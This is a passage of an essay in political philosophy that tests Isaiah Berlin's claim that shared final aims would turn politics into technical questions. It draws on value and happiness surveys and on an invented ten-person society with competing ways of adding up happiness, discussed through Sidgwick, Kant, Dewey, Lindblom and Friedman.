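| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | A varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Pleasure, enjoying life |
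| Achievement | Personal success | Being ambitious, being capable |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority |
| Security | Safety and stability | National security, social order |
| Conformity | Holding back from what would upset others | Politeness, obedience |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | Respect for tradition, humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Helpfulness, loyalty |
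| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice |

To see how the values are related, Schwartz calculated the correlation between people's ratings of each pair of items. A computer program then put the items on a flat map, placing them closer together the more alike people tended to rate them. In most samples the items fell into wedges of a circle, in roughly the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction, completing the circle. Conformity and tradition shared one wedge.

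Values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict. Freedom and creativity lie across from obedience, social order and respect for tradition. Equality and social justice lie across from wealth and authority. Schwartz explained this by the actions each value requires. For example, someone deciding whether to accept an arranged marriage may be unable to both follow custom and choose independently.

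Freedom, equality, security and tradition therefore belong to four different values, and some of them pull against each other. This doesn't refute the reduction claim, because means to the same end can conflict too. A family may have to choose between saving money and going on holiday, even if it wants both for the sake of happiness. A close connection between two values also doesn't show that people want one for the sake of the other. Pupils who do well at physics usually do well at mathematics too, but most of them don't study physics in order to get better at mathematics. The circle is good evidence of which values the same people hold, but it cannot show why they hold them.

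Schwartz thought happiness important but left it off his list because he reasoned that people become happy by attaining whatever they value, much as Butler had argued about pleasure. His survey therefore can't show whether people pursue the other values for the sake of happiness. The closest items are pleasure and enjoying life, which he classed under hedonism, and in many countries hedonism ranks below benevolence, universalism and self-direction.

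Schwartz also used the survey to test Rokeach's division between terminal and instrumental values. He put the terminal values in one list, as nouns, and the instrumental values in another, mostly as adjectives. If people thought of them as two kinds of value, the two lists should have occupied different parts of the map, but they were largely mixed together. "Clean" lay near social order, for example, and "broad-minded" near equality. Schwartz concluded that the distinction made little difference to how people answered. In some cases it is hardly more than grammar, since "pleasure" was on one list and "enjoying life" on the other.

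The division may still reveal differences between people. Allen, Hung Ng and Wilson (2002), in *A functional approach to instrumental and terminal values*, found that consumers who favoured terminal values cared more about what products symbolise and how they feel about them, while those who favoured instrumental values took a more practical view of cars and sunglasses. But this difference between shoppers does not show that the list of terminal values contains what people ultimately want.

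### How many aims there are

Jennifer Talevich and colleagues produced a much longer list in *Toward a Comprehensive Taxonomy of Human Motives* (2017). They collected 161 motives from about a century of psychological writing, had people judge how similar the motives were, and used these judgements to arrange them in a tree with five levels. The top level has three broad groups: meaning, communion and agency. Communion is roughly about relationships with other people, and agency about making one's own way in the world. These three divide into nine narrower groups, including morality and virtue, religion and spirituality, family, health, and financial and occupational success.

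Happiness is not at the top of the tree, but the tree groups motives by similarity, not by what people want them for, so it doesn't show whether people want other things for the sake of happiness. Someone may group "being a good parent" with "having close friends" under communion without wanting either as a means to communion, just as a biologist classes wolves as mammals because of their traits.

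The number of groups at the top also depends on where the researchers stop. The usual procedure for building such a tree starts with each item on its own and joins the two most similar groups at each step. With 161 motives, the 160th step always leaves a single group, whatever people said. A researcher looking for one underlying aim could call that group "happiness", but the name would mean no more than "what people want", because the group would contain every motive on the list.

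Schwartz's count of ten values depends on a similar choice. He treated the circle as continuous and the borders between values as partly a matter of convenience. He also sorted the ten into four larger groups, and in 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19. The count also depends on the original list, since a group can appear on the map only if the researchers included several items from it. Economic growth is missing from the circle because Schwartz asked about principles in people's own lives.

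So Schwartz's ten values and Talevich's three groups are not counts of final aims. To count final aims, researchers would have to ask people Aristotle's question about each item, which is whether they would still choose it if nothing resulted from it. Someone who answered yes for freedom, equality and happiness would have at least three final aims, however close together those items were on a map.

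### How happy people would like to be

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) tested the common assumption that people want as much as possible of anything good. They asked 2,392 people in nine countries and territories what level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem they would choose if they could. The happiness scale ran from 0, meaning only sadness and no happiness ever, to 100, meaning only happiness and no sadness ever.

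On average, people chose about 70 to 80 out of 100 for these goods. Fewer than one in ten chose the maximum for happiness, compared with more than a third for health. Hornsey and colleagues also asked how long people would like to live if a pill kept them young, and the median answer was 120 years.

They expected people to want less in what they call holistic cultures, which are influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions stress that good and bad come together and that circumstances keep changing. The average for the five personal goods was about 74 in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, compared with 80 in Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States. A second study of 27 countries and territories, with 5,650 respondents after excluding inattentive ones, found averages of 72 in holistic cultures and 78 in the others.

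These answers tell against the idea that people want to maximise pleasant feeling. They do not refute the claim that people want only happiness, because someone could want a moderate amount of it and nothing else. In the notation of the first section, the reduction claim requires only that a person's utility U depend on happiness alone. It could be, for example,

U(h) = −(h − 75)²

where h is the person's happiness on the scale from 0 to 100. This person wants exactly 75, and would give up any amount of freedom or health to get there. Probably few people are like this. Someone who wants to keep some sadness may be thinking of grief for a dead friend, in which case the friend matters to them as well as the feeling. But other people may think that constant happiness would stop feeling like happiness, and they would be choosing 75 for the sake of happiness after all. Paul Bain, quoted in the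 Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness*, says that the vast majority of people want more happiness than sadness but don't want to get rid of sadness.

How much of something people want is also a poor guide to how much it matters to them. A man may want a perfectly tidy desk and a moderately happy marriage, and still care far more about the marriage. So the fact that more people chose the maximum for health than for happiness does not show that health matters more to them. Experiments in which people had to give up one for the other are a better test.

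Hornsey and colleagues also asked what people wanted for their society, including freedom, equality of opportunity, morality, national security and freedom from crime. Happiness was not on the list. People again mostly chose levels well below the maximum. In the first study, the averages were about 71 in the holistic cultures and 73 in the others. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups of cultures. If wanting less than the maximum showed that people do not want happiness for its own sake, it would show the same about freedom and equality of opportunity.

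The averages for a few countries in the second study show how much the personal ideals vary.

| Country | Ideals for one's own life | Ideals for society |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 84.4 | 71.9 |
| Brazil | 82.3 | 71.9 |
| Philippines | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| United States | 81.4 | 79.0 |
| Sweden | 73.6 | 69.5 |
| Germany | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| Japan | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| South Korea | 64.4 | 61.3 |

### The satisfaction of a perfect person

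Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) took a different approach to a similar question in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a label psychologists use for the societies where they have done most of their research. The study combined answers the team collected from 12,819 people in 49 countries with an older set from 7,167 people in 41. The abstract gives a total of 61 countries, but the largest combined analysis covers 66.

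The researchers used the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five statements such as "You are satisfied with your life". Respondents first said how well each statement described them. Then they rated from 1 to 9 how much "the ideal or perfect person" would agree that it described him or her. The researchers counted an answer of 7 as "very happy".

In their own data, 97 percent of people put the ideal level of happiness at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15 percent chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but did not want to be happier. In Germany 86 percent and in Iceland 84 percent put the ideal at "very happy" or above. In Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan, 70 percent or more put it lower, and the highest share, 81.5 percent, was in Bhutan, the country best known for making happiness an official goal.

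The wording makes these figures hard to interpret. A Japanese student may want very much to be happy and still think that a perfect person would always be trying to improve, and so would never be satisfied. Krys and colleagues mention this ideal of self-improvement, and concede that they do not know whether people described what they would like to be or what they think they ought to be. Someone's picture of a perfect person may also leave out things they want badly for themselves, such as rest.

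The samples are another weakness. *Personal Life Satisfaction as a Measure of Societal Happiness* (Krys, 2020), a paper from the same project, reports that most participants were students in higher education, that their average age was 25, and that the target was 200 people per country. *Happiness Meanders* (Krys, Teyssier and colleagues, 2026) adds that local collaborators recruited them through academic networks between 2017 and 2019. Such samples may not show what Nigerian farmers or German pensioners want.

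### The explanation from climate

Krys and colleagues trace the differences to climate. The Gulf Stream carries warm water towards northwestern Europe, where winters are up to 10°C milder than the average for the same latitude. Paris is further north than Vladivostok, but its coldest month averages about 3°C, compared with −18°C in Vladivostok. Krys and colleagues argue that mild winters, steady rain and fewer diseases left Europeans with time and resources for more than survival, which let them make a high level of happiness their ideal.

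Countries with cool, well-watered climates, less disease in the past and fewer natural disasters have higher ideals of satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.52 after allowing for how satisfied people actually are. When the researchers also controlled for how WEIRD each country is, the direct effect of the environment almost disappeared. They conclude that a gentle environment helped to produce WEIRD societies, which then came to idealise happiness. But the figures would be the same if rich democracies idealised happiness for another reason, such as advertising or Protestantism, and happened to lie mostly in cool, wet places.

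Countries are not independent cases either. Germany, Austria and Switzerland, for example, share much of their history as well as their climate. Answers that students gave between 2017 and 2019 also can't show what people idealised when these cultures were forming. Krys and colleagues accept that climate is only part of the explanation and that politics and religion need study.

The figures from Hornsey and colleagues make the explanation look even weaker. Germany ranks second in the data of Krys and colleagues, but its average for the five personal goods in the 27-country study is the fifth lowest, about one point above Japan's. Mexico and Brazil, with very different climates, rank first and second. The two studies asked different questions of different people, and the average in the second covers health and freedom as well as happiness. Still, if living by the Gulf Stream had led Germans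 to want the maximum of good things, their average should be further above Japan's.

### Why some people want less happiness

Psychologists' debate about these findings closely resembles the debate over the reduction claim. Krys and colleagues say that much of the research treats meaning, harmony and spirituality as valuable only insofar as they raise life satisfaction. They propose instead that each is a separate part of a good life, and that people and cultures combine the parts in different proportions. They cite a study of 132 countries by Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, in which people in happier countries reported less meaning in life on average, with a correlation of −0.33.

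That shows that satisfaction and meaning are different things, but not which of them people would give up for the other. The pattern also comes from comparing countries, and it could be the opposite within a country. Krys and colleagues accept that happiness is the ultimate goal for many people, "maybe even most", and argue only that the others are too numerous to treat as flukes.

People's reasons for being wary of happiness are better evidence of their final aims than how much happiness they want. In a review summarised by Krys and colleagues, Mohsen Joshanloo and Dan Weijers found several such reasons around the world. Some people believe that happiness brings bad luck. They may still want only happiness and be afraid of losing it. Others believe that being happy makes someone a worse person, or that pursuing happiness harms other people. If they would still hold back from happiness after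 learning that becoming a worse person would reduce nobody's happiness, they want goodness for its own sake.

*Family First* (2023), which compares 49 cultures, begins from evidence that many people value their family's happiness above their own. This is compatible with the claim that all social goals come down to happiness, but it makes it less likely that everyone wants happiness for the same people. A mother who puts her family first may vote against a policy that makes strangers happier.

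Religion is the hardest case to classify. In the World Values Survey, about half of the variation in how important people say religion is comes from differences between countries. People in most secular Western countries give it little importance, while people in the Middle East, Africa and Latin America place it near the top. Krys and colleagues describe an Islamic tradition in which giving in to happiness may distract people from the right way. One believer may follow that way for the greater happiness of paradise, while another may follow it because God commands it and would do so even without paradise. Both would give religion the highest rating on a survey, and both might say that a perfect person is only moderately satisfied.

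## What is left to decide if everyone agrees that happiness is the aim

Suppose surveys had instead shown that people everywhere want only happiness, in a narrow sense that a questionnaire can measure exactly. According to Berlin's conditional, experts could then take over from politicians. We can test this with a small invented society whose members agree on the aim and on every fact. If they still disagree about what to do, their disagreement is not about method.

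### Three policies for ten people

The society has ten members. Researchers score each member's happiness from 0 to 10, and everyone accepts the scores. Six members are better off than the other four, and the government has to choose one of three policies.

| Policy | Each of the six | Each of the four | Total | Sum of natural logarithms | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 64 | 18.02 | 4 |
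| Y | 7 | 5 | 62 | 18.11 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 60 | 17.92 | 6 |

A member who wants the most total happiness will choose X, while one who thinks the least happy should come first will choose Z.

A third member adds up the natural logarithms of the scores, which makes an extra point count for more the lower a person starts. Moving from X to Y raises each of the four from 4 to 5, a gain of about 0.22 per person, and lowers each of the six from 8 to 7, a loss of about 0.13 per person. The gains total 0.89 and the losses 0.80, so Y is better than X. Moving from Y to Z would gain 0.73 and lose 0.92, so this member prefers Y to both X and Z.

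All three want nothing but happiness, and they agree on every number in the table, yet they choose different policies.

Inequality may well make the four unhappy by causing envy, and an extra pound may well do more for a poor person than for a rich one, but the scores already include these effects. People often raise such points to turn a dispute like this back into one about facts, but they don't settle it. Economists also use logarithms for income, because doubling someone's income seems to add roughly the same amount to their life satisfaction whether they start rich or poor. The member who chose Y applies logarithms to happiness itself, which amounts to saying that a point of happiness matters more when an unhappy person gets it. Unlike the claim about income, this can't be checked with a survey, because it isn't a claim about how happy anyone is.

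The members also cannot test the aggregation rules to see which works best, because they would first have to decide what counts as working. Each rule is best by its own standard, since adding up the scores is best when judged by total happiness and looking only at the lowest score is best when judged by the lowest score.

The three rules belong to one family. If *h* is a person's score, a government can rank policies by the sum, over all ten people, of

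*h*^(1−*a*) / (1−*a*)

where the number *a* sets how much extra weight the less happy receive. When *a* is 0, this is the plain total. When *a* is 1, the formula breaks down and the logarithm takes its place. As *a* grows without limit, only the lowest score matters. In this society, X is best if *a* is below about 0.8, Y if it is between 0.8 and 2.4, and Z if it is higher. So the members can reduce their whole quarrel to the size of one number, as officials do when they write weights into their appraisals, but they still have to choose the number.

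The choice of scale matters too. Suppose the researchers had numbered the same answers from 2 to 12 instead of 0 to 10. Nobody's life would be any different, and the members who look at the total or the lowest score would choose as before. But the member who uses logarithms would switch from Y to X, by 20.98 to 20.97. To use that rule, people must first agree on what counts as zero happiness.

Berlin himself objected to adding up happiness. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, describes a 1951 letter to the American diplomat George Kennan in which Berlin recalled Ivan Karamazov, the Dostoevsky character who rejects worlds of happiness if they require the torture of one innocent child. Berlin asked what even the most humane utilitarian could say to him. Someone who adds up happiness scores has to accept the torture if enough other people gain, but someone who looks only at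 the lowest score can refuse it and still care about nothing but happiness. Many people would instead refuse because the child has a right not to be tortured, and that reason would count against the claim that all social goals come down to happiness.

### How many people there should be

Governments also affect how many people there will be, for example through child benefits and the supply of family homes. Suppose one policy leads to a society of ten people who each score 7 for happiness, and another to a society of twenty people who each score 4. The larger society has more happiness in total, 80 against 70, but the smaller one has a higher average. Everyone within each society is equally happy, so deciding how much extra weight to give the less happy cannot settle which society is better.

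Both the total and the average lead to results that most people find hard to accept. By the total, a society of 701 people who each score 0.1 is better than the ten who score 7. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). By the average, adding an eleventh person who scored 6, enjoyed her life and harmed nobody would make things worse, because the average would fall from 7 to about 6.9.

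Some philosophers propose a compromise in which a new life counts in favour of a policy only if its happiness is above some threshold. With a threshold of 1, the ten people contribute 6 points each and the twenty contribute 3 each, so the two societies tie at 60. A higher threshold favours the ten and a lower one the twenty, so the answer again depends on a number that people have to choose.

Part of this dispute is factual. Anyone who compares totals for populations of different sizes assumes that a score of 0 marks a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. But someone who rates her satisfaction at 2 out of 10 in a survey may still be very glad to be alive, and researchers could ask such people whether they are. If they found that 2 was the neutral point, the scores of 7 and 4 would become 5 and 2, and the smaller society would have the larger total. Even a perfect measurement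 of the neutral point, however, would not settle whether a parliament has any reason to bring more happy people into existence, or only a reason to make existing people happy.

### One's own happiness or everyone's

The ten people have so far looked at the scores as impartial outsiders would. If each instead wants only their own happiness, the six prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and the four prefer exactly the reverse. More research won't make them agree, because each is already right about which policy serves their own aim. In a vote, X would beat either alternative by six to four, but this would show only that the six outnumber the four.

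Mill and Greene both looked for a way from one's own happiness to everyone's. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge utilitarian of the generation after Mill, worked on the same problem in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) and admitted that he could not solve it. He found two principles that each seemed self-evident on careful reflection. One is that it is reasonable for people to aim at their own greatest happiness over their whole lives. The other is that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. The two principles conflict when people can help others only by making their own lives less happy overall.

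Sidgwick thought this argument could persuade some egoists. Suppose one of the six says that X is good because it makes him happy, and means that his happiness is good in itself and not just good for him. Then he has to explain why the same amount of happiness in one of the four is not equally good. But if he claims only that he has reason to seek his own happiness, and nothing about what is good in general, he does not contradict himself, and Sidgwick had no further argument against him.

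The egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for somebody else's. Sidgwick replied that one could equally ask why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in thirty years, when he may be a very different person. Anyone who thinks the first question needs an answer should probably think the same of the second. This makes prudence look less obviously rational than most people suppose, but it gives nobody a reason to be impartial.

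Pursuing one's own happiness and pursuing everyone's often require the same conduct. Laws punish theft, neighbours think badly of cheats, and generous people enjoy being generous. Sidgwick saw that these incentives make the two aims agree more often but not always, since some people can gain by wronging others and feel no remorse. The aims would always agree only if the universe reliably rewarded duty, and he could not prove that it does. He ended the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* by saying that, without such proof, the attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct was bound to fail.

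Officials can avoid the problem because their job requires them to be impartial, but voters aren't required to be. One of the six may vote for X because it suits her and another for Z out of concern for the four, even if both understand the policies perfectly.

### Disputes that a shared aim would settle

Some disputes would disappear. Suppose a proposed policy W gives the six 5 points each and the four 3 points each. W is worse than X, Y and Z for everyone, so the members will reject it whichever aggregation rule they prefer, even if they are all egoists. People sometimes support policies like W by mistake, or because they value something that makes nobody happier, such as keeping a custom that everyone has come to hate. If the reduction claim were true, they would drop such a policy as soon as they understood its effects.

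Policy V would give the six 7 points each and the four 6 points each. Its total is 66, its lowest score is 6 and its logarithms add up to 18.84, so it beats or equals X, Y and Z on every measure in the table. Yet the six would each lose a point compared with X, and if they were egoists they would vote against it. If everyone cared about everyone's happiness, the political fight would end, even if people disagreed about how to add happiness up. They could leave researchers to find out whether V would have the effects its supporters expect.

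Questions about the side effects of a vaccine, or how many landlords will leave the market, could be treated the same way. Berlin accepted that a single clear purpose can be useful. According to Spisiak, he thought open-ended questioning was little help in battles or operating rooms. He also noticed that totalitarian governments describe every situation as an emergency of this sort, so that nobody may question the purpose.

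### Means that people care about

Experts can take charge of means only if means can be separated from ends. The British economist Lionel Robbins relied on this separation in 1932. Caldas and Neves explain that for Robbins, economics could be free of value judgements because economists studied the relationship between ends and scarce means, and left it to others to say what the ends should be.

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal came to disagree. His *Ends and Means in Political Economy* (1933) examined the hope that economists could divide any process into a starting situation, several possible means and an end, and confine all value judgements to the end. He argued that they need a third category, by-effects, for what a policy brings about without aiming at it. People also have opinions about the means themselves. A government that wants cheaper housing might clear an old neighbourhood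 and build towers with conscripted labour. An economist who reports only that rents will fall has in effect decided that the lost neighbourhood and the conscription don't matter.

This is a serious objection to how governments often use experts, because governments tend to ask for lower rents or stable prices rather than happiness. It is a weaker objection to the collapse claim. If people want only happiness, then conscription matters only through the misery it causes, which the researchers have already counted in the scores. People who would object to a means even if it left every score the same are a problem for the reduction claim, which the example assumes.

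The American philosopher John Dewey went further than Myrdal. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) and other works, he denied that people first have an end and then look for a way to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log she could use as a bridge, but it is narrow, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. By the time she has worked out how to get to the lake, she no longer wants to go. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before knowing what reaching it would require and what it would lead to.

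A defender of the collapse claim can say that the woman always had a fixed end, which was to enjoy the day without being hurt. Dewey had a reply to this too. Suppose a man who buys cheap, durable suits and cares little for style now needs one for interviews that may get him a much better job. He has reasons to care more about style, and perhaps less about durability, but he can't work out from his old priorities how much more or less. He has to settle the weights while he compares the actual suits, and his tastes may change as he does so.

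The ten people could similarly all agree to put the least happy person first, then find a year later that this obliges them to raise one person's happiness from 4 to 4.1 instead of raising the other nine from 5 to 10. Many of them would probably decide that they had not meant that. On Dewey's account, they applied their rule correctly and are learning from the result what they want. Experts applying the rule for them would miss this unless they kept asking the ten people.

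Dewey was closer to the collapse claim than Berlin in one respect, because he thought that people could test value judgements by experience. To judge that something is good is to predict that people who act on the judgement will be satisfied with the results, and the prediction may turn out to be wrong. But the evidence is how the people affected respond, after reflection, to living with those results, so the test requires the public's participation in a way that an engineer's test of a bridge does not.

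Dewey was also wary of taking people's word for their ends. In a passage McDonald quotes, Dewey wrote that the measure of how much someone values an end is "not what he says about its preciousness" but the care he takes over the means. If the six declared that they wanted everybody's happiness and then campaigned for X against V, Dewey would have doubted that they valued it as much as they said.

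### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on aims

People can also reach agreement in the opposite order. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described this in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), using the example of an official responsible for inflation. The official could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, work out how much of each is worth how much of the others, and then compare every possible policy, from strict central control to no controls. Alternatively, the official could aim at level prices, keep one or two other goals in mind and ignore the rest.

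Lindblom argued that officials use the less thorough method because the thorough one is beyond anybody's powers. They do not even know their own priorities in advance, and discover how much unemployment they would accept for steadier prices only when they must choose between particular policies. *Muddling Through*, his comparison of the two methods, therefore gives the usual test of a good policy as analysts "directly agreeing on a policy", even if they do not agree that it is the best means to a shared objective. In his example, American liberals wanted to extend old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives hoped that extending it would reduce union demands for private pensions.

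The ten people could settle on Y in the same way. The four might accept it because it is better for them than X, and the six because it is better for them than Z. The member who uses logarithms thinks Y is the best policy. A sensible mediator would propose Y without asking anyone to defend an aggregation rule.

Lindblom's argument is consistent with Berlin's conditional but makes it less important, since politics can produce settlements without agreement on ends. But a settlement shows only that the parties can accept it. The ten might all agree on a policy that ruins the harbour for the next generation, because nobody from that generation is there to object.

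### Who decides

Even if the questions are technical, we still have to decide who answers them. If questions of value are factual, some people will be better than others at answering them, and it seems to follow that these people should have the power. Spisiak shows that Berlin thought this sequence of ideas dangerous and traced it through the eighteenth-century French philosopher Helvétius, who wanted to base morals and politics on pleasure and pain alone. In the letter to Kennan, Berlin said that liberals like the two of them would rather people chose badly than not at all.

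Kant made the classic case against government by benevolent experts in his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, where he called paternal government the greatest despotism. He gave two reasons. One is that people disagree about what happiness is and keep changing their minds, so no general law can rest on it. This reason does not apply to the ten people, who agree on exactly what happiness is and how to measure it.

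The other reason would hold even if nobody disagreed. Kant thought the purpose of a state is to let each person's freedom coexist with everybody else's under general laws, and that this purpose "has nothing to do with" people's natural aim of being happy. Under a paternal government, he argued, adults would have to wait, like children, for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and they would have no rights at all. So if an official forces one of the ten to take up a hobby that will certainly raise her score, Kant would object that the official had no right to, even if she enjoys it.

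Someone who believes that people want only happiness can answer that the person the official compels has nothing to complain about. If she resents the compulsion, her happiness score will be lower, and the official should have counted that. If she doesn't, she has what she wants. Kant could accept all of this and say that it misses the point, because what people may do to one another does not depend on what anyone wants. The collapse claim assumes that every political question is about how to reach some end. If Kant is right, citizens who share an end still have to decide what they may force each other to do for it.

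His principle settles fewer questions than it may seem to. He proposed testing a law by asking whether a whole people could possibly agree to it. A war tax in proportion to wealth passes, even if the people who pay it think the war is unnecessary. The test rules out a tax that exempts some landowners but not others of the same class, and it would rule out a law that gave the six their higher scores as a birthright. Otherwise it would probably allow X, Y and Z alike and leave the government to choose.

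In *On public happiness*, Roodt (2014) develops a position close to Kant's. She revives the phrase "public happiness", which Rousseau and several leaders of the American and French revolutions used for the freedom of citizens to help decide the laws they live under. Roodt argues that this freedom is separate from how well people's private lives go, since a ruler might let everyone prosper and still make all the decisions himself. She also distinguishes between explaining a political choice and justifying it. One of the six can explain her vote by saying that X makes her life go better, but this gives the four no reason to accept X. This is again the gap Sidgwick found between one's own happiness and everyone's. However, the ten people want only the kind of happiness on the questionnaire, so calling the freedom to make laws "happiness" does not make them want it.

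In 2012 Jeremy Waldron, who held Berlin's old professorship, made the related complaint that Berlin had reduced political philosophy to the study of the ends of life, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Jeremy Waldron delivers the inaugural Chichele Lecture*. Waldron thought that institutions such as representation, two-chamber parliaments and the separation of powers raise difficult questions of value themselves, including about people's dignity. In effect, he was defending the importance of the constitutional problems of the saintly anarchists, which Berlin had dismissed.

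Even when a disagreement is purely factual, a society may need to act before anyone has resolved it. Jeremy Waldron calls this situation the "circumstances of politics", in which people feel the need for a common decision although they disagree. Latham-Gambi argues in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* that the need to act together is the more fundamental part of it. Suppose the ten all want Y's scores, but half believe a new tax will produce them and half believe it will not. Berlin compared such questions to arguments between doctors, but patients can choose for themselves which doctor to follow, whereas the ten can have only one tax system. They might follow whoever has the best record of forecasts, which is a technical solution. Or they might vote, because each of them has to live with the result and wants an equal say. People who want an equal say even when it leads to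 worse decisions have an aim besides happiness, or a belief about rights like Kant's.

### Writing the aim to suit oneself

People also still worry that whoever sets an aim for society will choose one that suits themselves. Churches have proposed the salvation of souls, and revolutionary parties the victory of the class they claimed to lead. Kant is an example too, despite his principles. He argued that only men who were their own masters should vote. A wigmaker could vote because he sells a product, but a barber could not because he sells only his labour. Shop assistants and domestic servants were also excluded, while philosophy professors like Kant qualified.

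This can easily happen without anybody lying, as the example of the ten people shows. The six can defend adding up the scores as the only rule that counts each point equally, which gets them X, and the four can defend putting the least happy first as simple decency, which gets them Z. Both arguments are respectable and impartial in form, but each comes most naturally to the people it benefits.

One response is to agree on a procedure, such as elections with protection for minorities, without specifying an aim. But people need some standard for choosing between procedures, so they still face the question of aims. The usual proposal is to favour procedures that leave people able to pursue whatever goals they turn out to have. This resembles Rawls's idea of primary goods, and it makes freedom the standard instead of happiness.

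A different response is to have people choose the rule without knowing which of the ten they will be. The economist John Harsanyi used this idea in the 1950s, and Rawls used it later. Harsanyi reasoned that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would want the highest average. In the example that means X, which averages 6.4 against 6.2 for Y and 6 for Z. Rawls thought that people choosing their whole future this way would protect themselves against the worst outcome. He was writing about primary goods, not happiness, but his reasoning leads to Z if applied to the scores. This method stops people from choosing a rule because it favours them, but it leaves open how cautious they should be, and Harsanyi and Rawls never agreed on that.

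### Agreeing on the rule as well

Berlin can still be defended. The ten people disagree only because they haven't fully specified what they want. "Happiness" is only part of an end, and the complete end would be something like "the largest sum of the logarithms of happiness, among however many people, counting everyone equally". If they all wanted that, they would all choose Y, and only questions of method would remain.

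This is correct. In the notation of the first section, U would have to cover complete outcomes, including every person's happiness, the number of people, how the government acted and who had a say. People who shared such a U could disagree about policy only if they disagreed about the facts. In this form the collapse claim is nearly a truth of logic, apart from Kant's objection that rights are not ends at all.

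Berlin probably meant something like this. He counted justice and equality among the ends that people pursue, so he would have called the dispute over X, Y and Z a disagreement about ends. He qualified the claim a few years later. According to Spisiak, Berlin accepted that a society with one overriding purpose would still have secondary ends, and that people who share an ultimate end may interpret it differently.

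So the example refutes the argument from happiness, though it does not refute Berlin. The argument from happiness depends on the collapse claim applying as soon as people share happiness as their final aim, but the ten people share that aim completely and still don't agree on a policy. To reach a single U, they would also have to agree on how much extra weight to give the less happy, how to count people who may never be born, and whether to care about everyone or only themselves.

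The ten, or a whole society, might come to agree on an aggregation rule, as people have come to agree on moral questions that once divided them, including whether anyone may own slaves. But researchers could not discover the rule for them the way they might discover the effects of a tax. The ten would have to reach one by arguing, bargaining or voting, and by reconsidering it when they saw its results. Dewey would add that they might have to repeat the process whenever circumstances changed.

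## Studies of whether political disagreements are about facts or about values

The ten people in the invented society agree on every fact and still want different policies. Real voters rarely agree on the facts, so perhaps most of their political disagreement is factual and would disappear if everyone knew what each policy would do. Researchers can test this looser version of the collapse claim.

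### Friedman and Robbins on the minimum wage

The American economist Milton Friedman judged in a 1953 essay, reprinted as Friedman (1966), *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, that disinterested citizens of Western countries disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different consequences. Progress in economics could in principle remove these disagreements, leaving differences in basic values, "about which men can ultimately only fight".

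Friedman's example was the minimum wage. He thought both sides wanted everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise low pay without putting many people out of work, while opponents predict that it will destroy enough jobs to increase poverty. He expected the two sides to come much closer to agreeing about the law if they agreed about its effects.

Lionel Robbins had used the same example to make a very different point in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He took it as elementary that holding wages above the market level causes unemployment. But a society might know this and still think it worth losing some jobs to get rid of very low wages, and economics could not prove that society wrong. When people disagree about ends, Robbins wrote, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live. He imagined a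 committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on whether charging interest is moral, but they might well agree on what happens when a state regulates interest rates, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting".

Friedman and Robbins can both be right, because Robbins was describing what happens when people disagree about ends, and Friedman was estimating how often they do. Friedman accepted that two people may expect the same consequences from a law and still take opposite sides. He regarded his own judgment as a factual one, which people should accept or reject on the evidence. Robbins thought that many pressing problems arise because the same people want incompatible things without noticing, such as cheap goods as shoppers and secure jobs as producers.

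Robbins had another reason to doubt that a shared aim would settle much. He denied that anyone can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, because no one can look into another person's mind. If he was right, even the question of which policy produces the most happiness is not purely factual. Modern researchers who average survey scores assume that a 7 means roughly the same thing for everyone who gives it.

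### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement. Doctors who differ about the cause of an illness *disagree in belief*. Two friends *disagree in attitude* when one wants to go to a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. They could know everything about the restaurants in town and still not agree on one.

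Most moral and political arguments involve disagreement about both facts and values. Stevenson thought that facts matter because learning something often changes what people want. But facts can resolve a disagreement only if people want different things *because* they believe different things. In a 1937 paper, he imagined a sympathetic person and a cold one arguing about public relief for the unemployed. Even if they discovered all its consequences, the sympathetic one might still call it good and the cold one bad.

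The political scientist Donald Stokes drew a related distinction for elections in 1963. On a *position issue*, parties and voters favour different policies. On a *valence issue*, everybody wants the same condition, such as prosperity or honest government, and each party tries to convince voters that it will provide it. Happiness looks like a valence issue, since no party opposes it, but a valence issue can easily contain a position issue. Everyone would like unemployment and inflation both to be low, but voters may disagree about how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

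To test Friedman's estimate, then, researchers need to measure beliefs and values separately and see which of them goes with people's opinions on policy.

### What economists disagree about

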